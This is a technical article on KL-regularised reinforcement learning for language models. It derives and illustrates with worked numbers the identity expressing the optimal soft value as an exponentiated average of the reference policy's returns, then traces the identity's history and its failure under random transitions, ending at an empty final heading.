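# The optimal soft value in KL-regularised reinforcement learning as an exponentiated average over the reference policy's returns

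## Text generation as a decision problem with a KL penalty

KL-regularised reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a model that already works fairly well. The model is rewarded for good outputs and penalised for behaving differently from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of itself from before training. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best-known application is to language models, where the reward comes either from an automatic check, such as checking the final answer to a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. The objective is older than this use. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to papers on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Ziegler,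 Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were among those who brought it to language models.

The best achievable score in a KL-regularised decision problem is the most reward, net of the penalty, that any policy could collect from a given starting point. Finding it usually means finding the best policy, which takes a lot of computation. For text generation, the best score is also an exponentiated average of reward over the reference model's outputs, so anyone who has that model can estimate the score by sampling. To state this exactly, we need to define the decision problem, the penalty, and two notions of value that are easy to confuse.

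### Prefixes, tokens and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats this as a Markov decision process. At each step, the decision-maker starts in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, collects a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For text, the state is the prefix (the prompt plus every token so far), the action is the next token, and appending that token to the prefix gives the next state.

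Suppose the prompt asks for 6 × 7. The first state is the prompt alone. The model emits "4", and the state becomes the prompt followed by "4". It then emits "2", followed by the end-of-sequence token that closes the response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which the closing token receives the whole reward, every earlier token receives zero, and the process then stays in a final state with no further reward. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer, the three tokens here receive 0, 0 and 1. Implementations for language models usually set the discount factor to 1, so that late rewards count in full, whereas classical reinforcement learning sets it lower (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

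Text generation is an unusual reinforcement learning problem because its transitions are deterministic, meaning that the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. By contrast, the thermostat in Lambert's introductory example controls whether the heater runs but not how fast the room warms. In text generation, all the randomness in a finished response comes from the model's own choice of tokens, and the identity depends on this.

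A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A language model is a policy because it gives each possible next token a probability after any prefix. A rollout is a completion sampled from some prefix to the end, and its return is the total reward from that prefix on. If the only reward comes at the end, the return is the finished response's score. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also allows rewards along the way and actions that are blocks of several tokens, and the same definitions apply.

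Much of the literature uses a coarser description, in which the prompt is the only state and the entire response is one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that practice mixes the two descriptions, because the reward model scores whole responses while the training algorithm computes values token by token. The coarse description can assign a value to a prompt but not to a half-written response, which a method for steering generation has to evaluate.

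### The penalty

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which departures cost something. At a prefix $s$, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over tokens drawn from $\pi$ rather than from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a policy rules out half of the reference model's outputs, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If a policy always picks a token to which the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is about 13.8 nats. If the reference model gives that token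 no chance, the divergence is infinite.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses this to write the KL divergence between their distributions over whole responses as an expected sum of token-level terms over the policy's own rollouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end.

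The objective is the expected return minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Big( r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence from the reference model. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, a policy that is always right but sits four nats from the reference model scores zero on the objective. A small $\beta$ permits large departures, but how small it must be to reach a given accuracy depends on the reference model. Dymetman calculates that the optimal policy answers correctly 90% of the time at $\beta \approx 0.23$ if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and at $\beta \approx 0.45$ if it is right half the time.

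Reward models make mistakes, and a policy trained to maximise the score without a KL penalty drifts towards text that exploits them. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model was still valid, and also to keep the text coherent and on topic. Drift also seems to erode old skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that how much a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task.

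Some language models are trained without the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, drops the KL term from its reinforcement learning, calls this common practice, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. The soft values below require $\beta > 0$.

### Two values for one prefix

How good is a half-written response? That depends on who finishes it.

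If the reference policy does, the natural measure is its average return from there, the reference mean value:

$$V_{\text{ref}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\text{return} \mid s\big].$$

When a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, this is simply the probability that the reference model gets the answer right from this prefix. The optimal soft value asks instead for the most that any policy could net from the same prefix after paying the penalty:

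$$V^{\star}(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\text{return} - \beta \sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\ \Big|\ s\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the steps from $s$ onwards. Both have a version that fixes the next token as well as the prefix, $Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ and $Q^{\star}(s,a)$. In the convention of Zhou and colleagues, $Q^{\star}$ includes no penalty for the token $a$ itself, only for the choices after it.

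A small case shows the gap. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, let $\beta$ be 0.25, and take a prefix from which the reference model finishes correctly one time in ten. The reference mean value is 0.1. To find the optimal soft value one has to compare policies. The cheapest way to raise the success rate to some level $\mu$ is to scale up all correct completions by one common factor and scale down all wrong ones by another, and Dymetman gives the cost in nats, which here comes to $\mu \log(\mu/0.1) + (1-\mu)\log((1-\mu)/0.9)$. Some values:

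| Success rate | KL from the reference policy (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.25 | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the reference policy itself) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The best policy succeeds about 86% of the time, and the optimal soft value is 0.46. This value is the policy's expected reward of 0.86 minus a KL penalty of 0.40, so it measures the best achievable penalised return rather than a success rate. The reference model's success rate from this point is 0.1. A policy that never fails does slightly worse than the best policy, because raising the success rate from 86% to 100% increases the penalty by more than it increases the expected reward.

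Changing $\beta$ changes the optimal soft value but not the reference mean value. For the same prefix, the optimal soft value is 0.16 at $\beta = 1$, 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.98 at $\beta = 0.01$. As Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Soft Policy Optimization*, the soft value falls toward the reference mean as $\beta$ grows without limit, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero it rises toward the highest reward among responses with nonzero probability under the reference model.

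The same contrast appears one token later. Suppose that at this prefix the reference model picks one token with probability 0.8 and then finishes correctly 5% of the time, and picks another with probability 0.2 and then finishes correctly 30% of the time. The two tokens have reference mean values of 0.05 and 0.30, and optimal soft values of 0.33 and 0.71.

With 0/1 rewards, the reference mean value and the optimal soft value still rank prefixes in the same order, since both rise with the reference model's chance of success. With graded rewards, the rankings can differ. Suppose the reference model always completes one draft to a score of 0.5, and completes another to a score of 1 four times in ten and to 0 otherwise. The first draft has the higher reference mean value, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second has the higher optimal soft value at $\beta = 0.25$, 0.78 to 0.5. A policy can't raise the first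 draft's expected score, because every ending the reference model might write scores the same, but it can raise the second's by making the endings that score 1 more likely.

### The identity in words

We found the value 0.46 in the table above by trying out policies, but the identity gives the same value using only rollouts from the reference policy. We sample these rollouts starting at the prefix, divide each return by $\beta$, and exponentiate it. We then average the results, take the logarithm of the average, and multiply by $\beta$. If we average over the reference policy's whole distribution of rollouts, this exponentiated average, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\text{return}/\beta)]$, equals the optimal soft value exactly.

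In the small case, ninety of every hundred rollouts fail and contribute $e^0 = 1$ each, while ten succeed and contribute $e^4 \approx 54.6$ each. The average is 6.36, its logarithm is 1.85, and a quarter of that is 0.4625, the figure in the table before rounding. The ten successes account for most of the average, contributing about 546 of the total of 636. The plain average of the same returns is 0.1, the reference mean value.

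*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the identity for a prompt and a complete response. Zhou and colleagues state it for every prefix and next token, assuming deterministic transitions. The next section derives the identity.

### Symbols

The papers that use these quantities write them with different letters, and in one case use the same letter for different things. The table translates the notation of three methods. A*-PO (Brantley and colleagues) trains a policy on soft values estimated in advance. Q# (Zhou and colleagues) learns the distribution of the reference policy's returns. Controlled decoding, from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), steers a frozen model using a value estimate.

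| Quantity and symbol here | A*-PO | Q# | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight, $\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | $1/\lambda$ |
| State and action, $s$ and $a$ | prompt $x$, whole response $y$ | prefix $x_h$, next token $y_h$ | prefix $[\mathbf{x}, y^t]$, next token $z$ |
| Reference mean value, $V_{\text{ref}}$ or $Q_{\text{ref}}$ | $v_{\text{ref}}$ (for 0/1 rewards) | $Q^{\pi^{\text{ref}},0}$ | $V^{\star}$ |
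| Optimal soft value, $V^{\star}$ or $Q^{\star}$ | $V^{\star}$ | $V^{\star,\eta}$, $Q^{\star,\eta}$ | none |

In the first row, controlled decoding multiplies the reward term by $\lambda$ and leaves the divergence unweighted. Dividing the objective by $\lambda$ gives $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so a large $\lambda$ permits large departures from the reference policy.

The third row is the easiest to misread because papers use $V^{\star}$ for different quantities. Mudgal and colleagues use it for the expected return when the base model finishes the response, which is the reference mean value; their definition contains no maximum and no penalty. Brantley and colleagues use it for the optimal soft value. For the prefix in the small case, the first quantity is 0.1 and the second is 0.46. Cohen and colleagues use $V^{\star}$ for the highest attainable reward, which would be 1, and a script $\mathcal{V}$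 for the soft value.

The definitions in Rafailov and colleagues need a smaller correction to match those used here. Their $V^{\star}$ is the optimal soft value, but their $Q^{\star}$ includes the reference model's log-probability in the reward, so it equals the $Q^{\star}$ used here plus $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. For the token that the reference model picks with probability 0.2 in the small case, this term lowers $Q^{\star}$ from 0.71 to 0.31.

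## Deriving the identity

The shortest proof ignores tokens and treats the whole response as a single choice. Fix a prompt, and let $y$ stand for a complete response and $r(y)$ for its total reward. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To build a candidate for the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divide by the sum of these products so that the new probabilities add up to one:

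$$\pi^{\star}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

This formula is common in work on language-model training. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, for instance, derive it with Lagrange multipliers and build their analysis on it. A change of variables proves that it is the optimum without any calculus. Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^{\star}$ and solve for the reward:

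$$r(y) = \beta \log Z + \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Then put this expression into the objective. For any policy $\pi$ whatever,

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\star}).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The divergence from $\pi^{\star}$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^{\star}$. So the maximum of $J$ is $\beta \log Z$, the exponentiated average, and $\pi^{\star}$ is the only policy that attains it. The only condition on the rewards is that $Z$ be finite, which holds whenever they are bounded.

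The last equation also shows that every other policy scores below the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^{\star}$. The same rearrangement works for probability distributions in general, and the learning theory tutorial *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) uses it to prove the general formula.

The proof also covers partial responses. If a prefix $s$ replaces the prompt and completions of $s$ replace the responses, the same argument gives $V^{\star}(s)$. This works for text because a policy can produce any distribution over completions by choosing its token probabilities.

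### Three possible responses

Suppose the reference model can write only three responses to a prompt, with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, and let $\beta = 0.5$.

| Reward | Reference probability | exp(reward/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products sum to $Z = 2.154$. The optimal soft value is half the logarithm of $Z$, which is $0.768 / 2 = 0.384$. The mean value under the reference policy is 0.25.

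We can check the answer without the identity by subtracting the KL penalty from the expected reward of the policy in the last column. The expected reward is 0.532. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.297 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.148 at $\beta = 0.5$. The difference is 0.384.

Other policies fall short of the optimum by the predicted amounts. The reference policy incurs no penalty and scores 0.25. Its divergence from $\pi^{\star}$ is 0.268 nats, and half of that is its shortfall of 0.134. A policy that always writes the best response gets a reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference policy is $\log 10 \approx 2.303$ nats. At this $\beta$, it therefore scores −0.15, which is worse than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

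### One token at a time

Working token by token gives the same value, and it also gives the best probabilities for the next token. Start from the end. A finished response has nothing left to earn, so its $V^{\star}$ is 0. Now take any earlier prefix $s$ and suppose we already know the optimal soft value of every prefix one token longer. Write $s'$ for $s$ with the token $a$ appended. Choosing $a$ earns $r(s,a)$ immediately and leaves $V^{\star}(s')$ as the most that a policy can net afterwards:

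$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^{\star}(s').$$

It remains to choose the next token's probabilities, so as to maximise the expected $Q^{\star}$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence at this prefix. That is the whole-response problem again, with tokens in place of responses and $Q^{\star}$ in place of the reward. The same argument therefore gives

$$V^{\star}(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^{\star}(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^{\star}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^{\star}(s,a) - V^{\star}(s))/\beta}.$$

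These are the soft Bellman equations. An ordinary Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions at each step. *Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) explains that "soft" refers to the logarithm of summed exponentials, a smooth approximation to that maximum.

As written, the recursion is nonlinear, because it computes each value from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of later values. Exponentiating removes the logarithm. Define $z(s) = \exp(V^{\star}(s)/\beta)$, which Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, calls the desirability of a state. Then

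$$z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\, z(s').$$

Each desirability is now a weighted sum of the desirabilities one token later, and the weights contain only known quantities. So the equation is linear in $z$, and we can unroll it by substituting it into itself. One substitution gives

$$z(s) = \sum_{a}\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{(r(s,a) + r(s',a'))/\beta}\, z(s'').$$

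The product of the two reference probabilities is the chance that the reference model writes $a$ and then $a'$, and the exponent contains the sum of the two rewards. Every further substitution adds one more token to the probability and one more reward to the exponent. At the end of the response $z$ equals 1, and what remains is an average of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ over complete rollouts:

$$V^{\star}(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\text{return}/\beta} \mid s\big], \qquad Q^{\star}(s,a) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\text{return}/\beta} \mid s, a\big].$$

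The best next-token probabilities follow from $Q^{\star}$:

$$\pi^{\star}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q^{\star}(s,a)/\beta}.$$

The unrolling relies on $s$ and $a$ fixing $s'$, since random transitions would put an average inside the exponential.

We can illustrate the recursion by splitting the three responses above into tokens. Suppose the reference model begins with token A with probability 0.6, after which the reward is always 0. Otherwise it begins with B, after which the reward is 0.5 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25. These are the same three responses with the same overall probabilities. After B, the average of $\exp(\text{return}/\beta)$ is $0.75 \times 2.718 + 0.25 \times 7.389 = 3.886$, so $Q^{\star}$ for B is $0.5 \log 3.886 = 0.679$. For A it is 0. Averaging over the first token gives $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3.886 = 2.154$, the same $Z$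 as before.

The optimal policy starts with B 72% of the time instead of 40%, and after B it gets the top reward 48% of the time instead of 25%. Multiplying 72% by 48% gives the 0.34 in the table, up to rounding. The divergence splits by token into 0.212 nats at the first token and an expected 0.085 nats at the second.

Because $V^{\star}$ accounts for everything that happens after a prefix, a trainer can cut a long generation in two and use $V^{\star}$ at the cut as the reward for the first part. *VAR RL Done Right* (Sun, Qu et al., 2026) does this for a model that draws images from coarse to fine resolution. It rewards the coarse stages with the soft value of the half-finished image and trains the fine stages separately on the final reward. The paper proves that this split leaves the overall optimum unchanged. In practice, it estimates the soft value from two rollouts of the policy being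 trained, whereas the identity calls for an average over the reference policy.

Sun and colleagues also define $Q^{\star}$ as the expected final reward under the optimal policy, with no penalty, and then give the exponentiated average as its formula. These quantities differ; in the three-response example, the expected reward is 0.532, while the exponentiated average, which is net of the penalty, is 0.384.

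### Why an average over the reference policy is enough

Samples from even a mediocre reference model determine how well the best policy would do, because the objective penalises departures from that same model. The reference model already generates any response worth making more likely with some probability, and the penalty for raising that probability depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The reference model's distribution over returns therefore contains both the available rewards and the information needed to calculate the penalty for obtaining each one more often.

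At the optimum, these prices balance. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^{\star}$ gives, for every response,

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta \log Z.$$

In the three-response example, the worst response has a reward of 0, but the optimal policy produces it less than half as often as the reference model does, so the KL term adds 0.384. The middle response has a reward of 0.5 and a KL penalty of 0.116. The best has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.616, because the optimal policy produces it 3.4 times as often as the reference model does. The net value is 0.384 for all three. If it were higher for one response than another, a policy could improve the objective by moving a little probability towards that response, so the net values must be equal at the optimum.

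The equation also shows why the average has to be exponential. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response $y$ by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)/Z$, where $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. A plain average of returns leaves out this reweighting and gives only the reference policy's expected return.

### How the value changes with β and the spread of returns

The optimal soft value lies between the reference policy's mean return and the highest return that policy can reach. It is at least the mean because a policy that copies the reference incurs no KL penalty, and it can't exceed the highest return because the penalty is never negative.

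Lowering $\beta$ moves the value up through this range, because a smaller $\beta$ means a smaller deduction for any fixed policy. van Niekerk and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ falls to zero, $Q^{\star}$ climbs to the optimal value of the problem without a penalty, which here is the best reachable return. How fast the value approaches it depends on how rare the best return is. Suppose the reference policy reaches the best return with probability $p$. The cheapest policy that always reaches it keeps only the completions with that return, in their original proportions, and pays exactly $\beta \log(1/p)$, so

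$$V^{\star} \ge \text{best return} - \beta \log(1/p).$$

In the three-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, this lower bound is 0.770 and the exact value is 0.772.

Expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ shows how the value approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows:

$$V^{\star} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta} + \frac{\text{third central moment}}{6\beta^2} + \dots,$$

where the mean, variance and third central moment all describe the return under the reference policy. The leading correction is the variance. If two prefixes have the same mean return, the one with more varied outcomes has the higher soft value when $\beta$ is large, because, as with the two drafts earlier, a policy can favour the good outcomes. For a prefix whose completions all score the same, every correction is zero.

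The three responses have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1125. The table compares the exact soft value with the first two terms of the expansion.

| β | Optimal soft value | Mean + variance/(2β) | How often the optimal policy writes the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 1.38 | over 99% |

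The two-term approximation is accurate when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of the returns. At $\beta = 0.05$ it gives a value above 1, which no policy can achieve here.

If the returns are Gaussian, all the later terms vanish and the soft value is exactly the mean plus $\text{variance}/(2\beta)$. The optimal policy's returns are then also Gaussian, with the same variance and a mean higher by $\text{variance}/\beta$. The KL penalty cancels half of this gain. The formula assumes that the reference model occasionally produces arbitrarily high returns. With a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's average return would be ten standard deviations above the reference model's, which is far too high to confirm with samples from the reference model.

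When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the whole distribution of returns comes down to the success probability $p$, and

$$V^{\star} = \beta \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this gives the soft value of 0.46 from the earlier example. Given an estimate of $p$ for a prefix, the formula gives the soft value at any $\beta$ without further sampling. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.25$ this factor is 54.6, which raises the odds from one to nine to about six to one. These odds correspond to the 86% success rate found earlier by comparing policies.

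When $\beta$ is small enough that $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ is much larger than 1, the formula is close to $1 - \beta \log(1/p)$. Each tenfold drop in the reference model's success rate then lowers the soft value by about $2.3\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a prefix from which the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts still has a soft value of 0.31, compared with a mean value of 0.001 under the reference model.

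### Where the identity comes from

The whole-response proof is a special case of a formula that is much older than reinforcement learning. For a function $g$ and a probability distribution $\nu$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[e^{g}\big] = \sup_{\mu}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g] - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)\big\},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over probability distributions. Setting $g = r/\beta$ and $\nu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, then multiplying by $\beta$, gives the identity for whole responses.

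Sources disagree about whom to credit for the formula. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) attributes it to a theorem in Gibbs's 1902 book on statistical mechanics and treats a 1975 result by Donsker and Varadhan as its dual, which holds $\mu$ fixed and recovers the KL divergence by maximising over functions $g$. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* instead credits Donsker and Varadhan with the general formula and Kullback with the finite case, which suffices for a language model with a maximum response length. In *The Gibbs variational principle and the Donsker-Varadhan lemma*, Rodríguez Gálvez proves both versions but admits being unable to follow Gibbs's original, so the modern statement probably differs somewhat from what Gibbs wrote.

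The step-by-step version came from control theory, where the aim is to steer a noisy physical system cheaply. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) credits Kappen with introducing path integral control in 2005. In Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, the system drifts at random, the controller can push it, and the cost of a push grows with its square. The equation for the lowest achievable cost is nonlinear. Kappen writes that cost as $-\lambda \log \psi$, and the nonlinear terms cancel if pushing is cheap in the directions where noise is strong and expensive where it is weak. The lowest achievable cost is then

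$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\text{cost}/\lambda}\big],$$

with the average over trajectories of the system when nobody steers it. Apart from the minus signs, which appear because Kappen counts costs instead of rewards, this is the identity, with $\lambda$ for $\beta$ and the unsteered system for the reference policy. Kappen notes that the expression has the form of a free energy in physics with $\lambda$ as the temperature, that the logarithmic substitution goes back to Schrödinger, and that control theorists had used it before.

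Todorov showed in 2009 that Kappen's squared cost agrees with a KL penalty. Over a short time step, the steered and unsteered systems each move to a Gaussian-distributed position, and the KL divergence between those Gaussians is proportional to the square of the push.

Todorov had carried the idea over to problems with discrete states in 2006, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*. There the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and its cost includes the KL divergence from the system's uncontrolled behaviour. The optimal value then satisfies the linear equation for $z$ derived above. Text generation fits this set-up closely, since choosing a token amounts to choosing the next prefix. The 2009 paper unrolls the equation into an average over uncontrolled trajectories and illustrates the trade-off with a fair coin. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of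 0, and the controller may bias the coin at an added cost equal to the KL divergence. The expected total cost is lowest when heads comes up 27% of the time. In the same paper, Todorov writes that the discrete results had no precursors and cites earlier work by Fleming and Mitter and by Kappen for the continuous ones.

Todorov also saw that, as a result, a learner can find the optimal values by watching a system that nobody is controlling. The 2006 paper's algorithm, Z-learning, makes a small update to an estimate of $z$ after each observed transition. The paper compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for every state and action. In simulated grid worlds, Z-learning converged as fast as Q-learning on a small problem and faster on a larger one.

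A separate line of work, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, rewards a policy for keeping its actions random. Zhou and colleagues, who developed Q#, cite a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues for the soft Bellman equations. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the available actions, penalising KL divergence from it is the same as rewarding entropy, up to a constant at each step. A language model used as the reference policy instead gives higher probability to sensible text.

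van Niekerk and colleagues bring these strands together in a form close to the one that language models need. They penalise divergence from an arbitrary reference policy, assume deterministic transitions, and show that $\exp(Q^{\star}/\beta)$ satisfies a linear equation. Their interest was in combining skills. Suppose several tasks differ only in their final rewards, and the exponentiated final reward of a new task is a weighted average of the exponentiated final rewards of the old ones. Linearity then makes the new task's $\exp(Q^{\star}/\beta)$ the same weighted average of the old ones. In a video game, their agent used this to solve new tasks without further training.

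Zhou and colleagues present the identity for prefixes and tokens as a known result and cite three papers for it. The earliest, *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo methods* (Piche, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), treats planning as inference about which future trajectories are likely to be optimal. Todorov had described the same correspondence between planning and inference for the linearly solvable problems. In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is the prior over responses, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ acts as the likelihood, $\pi^{\star}$ is the posterior, and $Z$ is its normalising constant. Estimating $V^{\star}$ from rollouts is therefore a case of the familiar statistical problem of estimating a normalising constant from samples of the prior.

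## When the identity holds and when it fails

The derivation relied on the prefix and the chosen token fixing the next prefix. Suppose instead that the next state $s'$ is random, as when an agent queries a live service whose replies vary. Choosing $a$ then leads to one of several futures, and the soft Bellman equation for $Q^{\star}$ has to average over them:

$$Q^{\star}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^{\star}(s')\big].$$

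Zhou and colleagues start from this general form and assume deterministic transitions only when they unroll it. Exponentiating the equation produces $\exp(\mathbb{E}[V^{\star}(s')]/\beta)$, but the unrolling requires $\mathbb{E}[\exp(V^{\star}(s')/\beta)]$. By Jensen's inequality, the second expression is at least as large as the first, with equality only if $V^{\star}$ is the same for every next state that can occur. Some randomness is therefore harmless. For example, a tool that stamps each reply with the time makes the next state random without changing the reward a policy can still get.

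Random transitions can raise the exponentiated average above the true soft value but never lower it below that value, so the average is an upper bound in any environment. The reference policy's mean value remains a lower bound.

### Luck and choice

To see how loose the upper bound can be, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and consider two prompts on which the reference model earns a reward of 1 in 5% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. The first prompt is a puzzle, which the model solves in 5% of rollouts. On the second, the model asks for a lottery ticket, and 5% of tickets win regardless of what the model writes.

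The exponentiated average is the same for both, because the returns have the same distribution:

$$0.1 \log\big(0.95 + 0.05\,e^{10}\big) \approx 0.70.$$

This is the true soft value for the puzzle, because a policy can make the correct solutions more likely. The lottery's true soft value is 0.05, since no choice of tokens changes the odds and the best policy is therefore the unchanged reference model. The average overstates the lottery's value fourteenfold because it would be correct only if a policy could choose to draw winning tickets.

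More rollouts can't distinguish the puzzle from the lottery, because both give the same distribution of returns. Whoever computes the average has to know where the randomness comes from.

### The two posteriors of control as inference

For the lottery, 0.70 would be the correct value if the policy could also change the odds of the draw, with a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence. The optimal policy would then raise the ticket's chance of winning to 99.9%. The divergence would be about 3 nats, giving a penalty of 0.30 and leaving a value of 0.70.

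*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains how this second problem arises. Control as inference attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable for whether that step was optimal, with the probability of yes proportional to the exponentiated reward. Conditioning on a yes at every step gives a posterior distribution over trajectories. If the transitions are deterministic, conditioning can shift only the actions towards high reward, so the posterior gives the soft-optimal policy.

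If the transitions are random, the exact posterior shifts their probabilities too, because a good outcome is evidence of favourable transitions. The resulting update for $Q$ contains $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\exp(V(s')/\beta)]$ where the true equation has $\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. An agent that acts on these values seeks risk because, as Levine points out, one excellent outcome can dominate the update even when more likely outcomes are terrible.

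Levine's remedy is to find the distribution closest to the exact posterior among those that keep the true transition probabilities and change only the policy. This is variational inference, and it restores the plain average over next states. The exponentiated average is the log-evidence multiplied by $\beta$, and the true soft value is the best lower bound on it achievable by changing only the policy. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the choice of exponentiated rewards arbitrary and attributes its popularity to the mathematical convenience of its equivalence with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning under deterministic dynamics.

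Deterministic transitions are sufficient for the identity but not necessary. In Todorov's control problems, the next state is random, but the identity holds because the controller can change the next-state probabilities, subject to a KL penalty. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) similarly applies exponential reweighting to an agent's moves between states. The moves look random, but the next state is parsed from the agent's own response, so a policy can alter their probabilities. The identity requires that a policy can change every source of randomness that affects the return, with a KL penalty of $\beta$ per nat, and appending tokens meets this condition.

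### The jackpot

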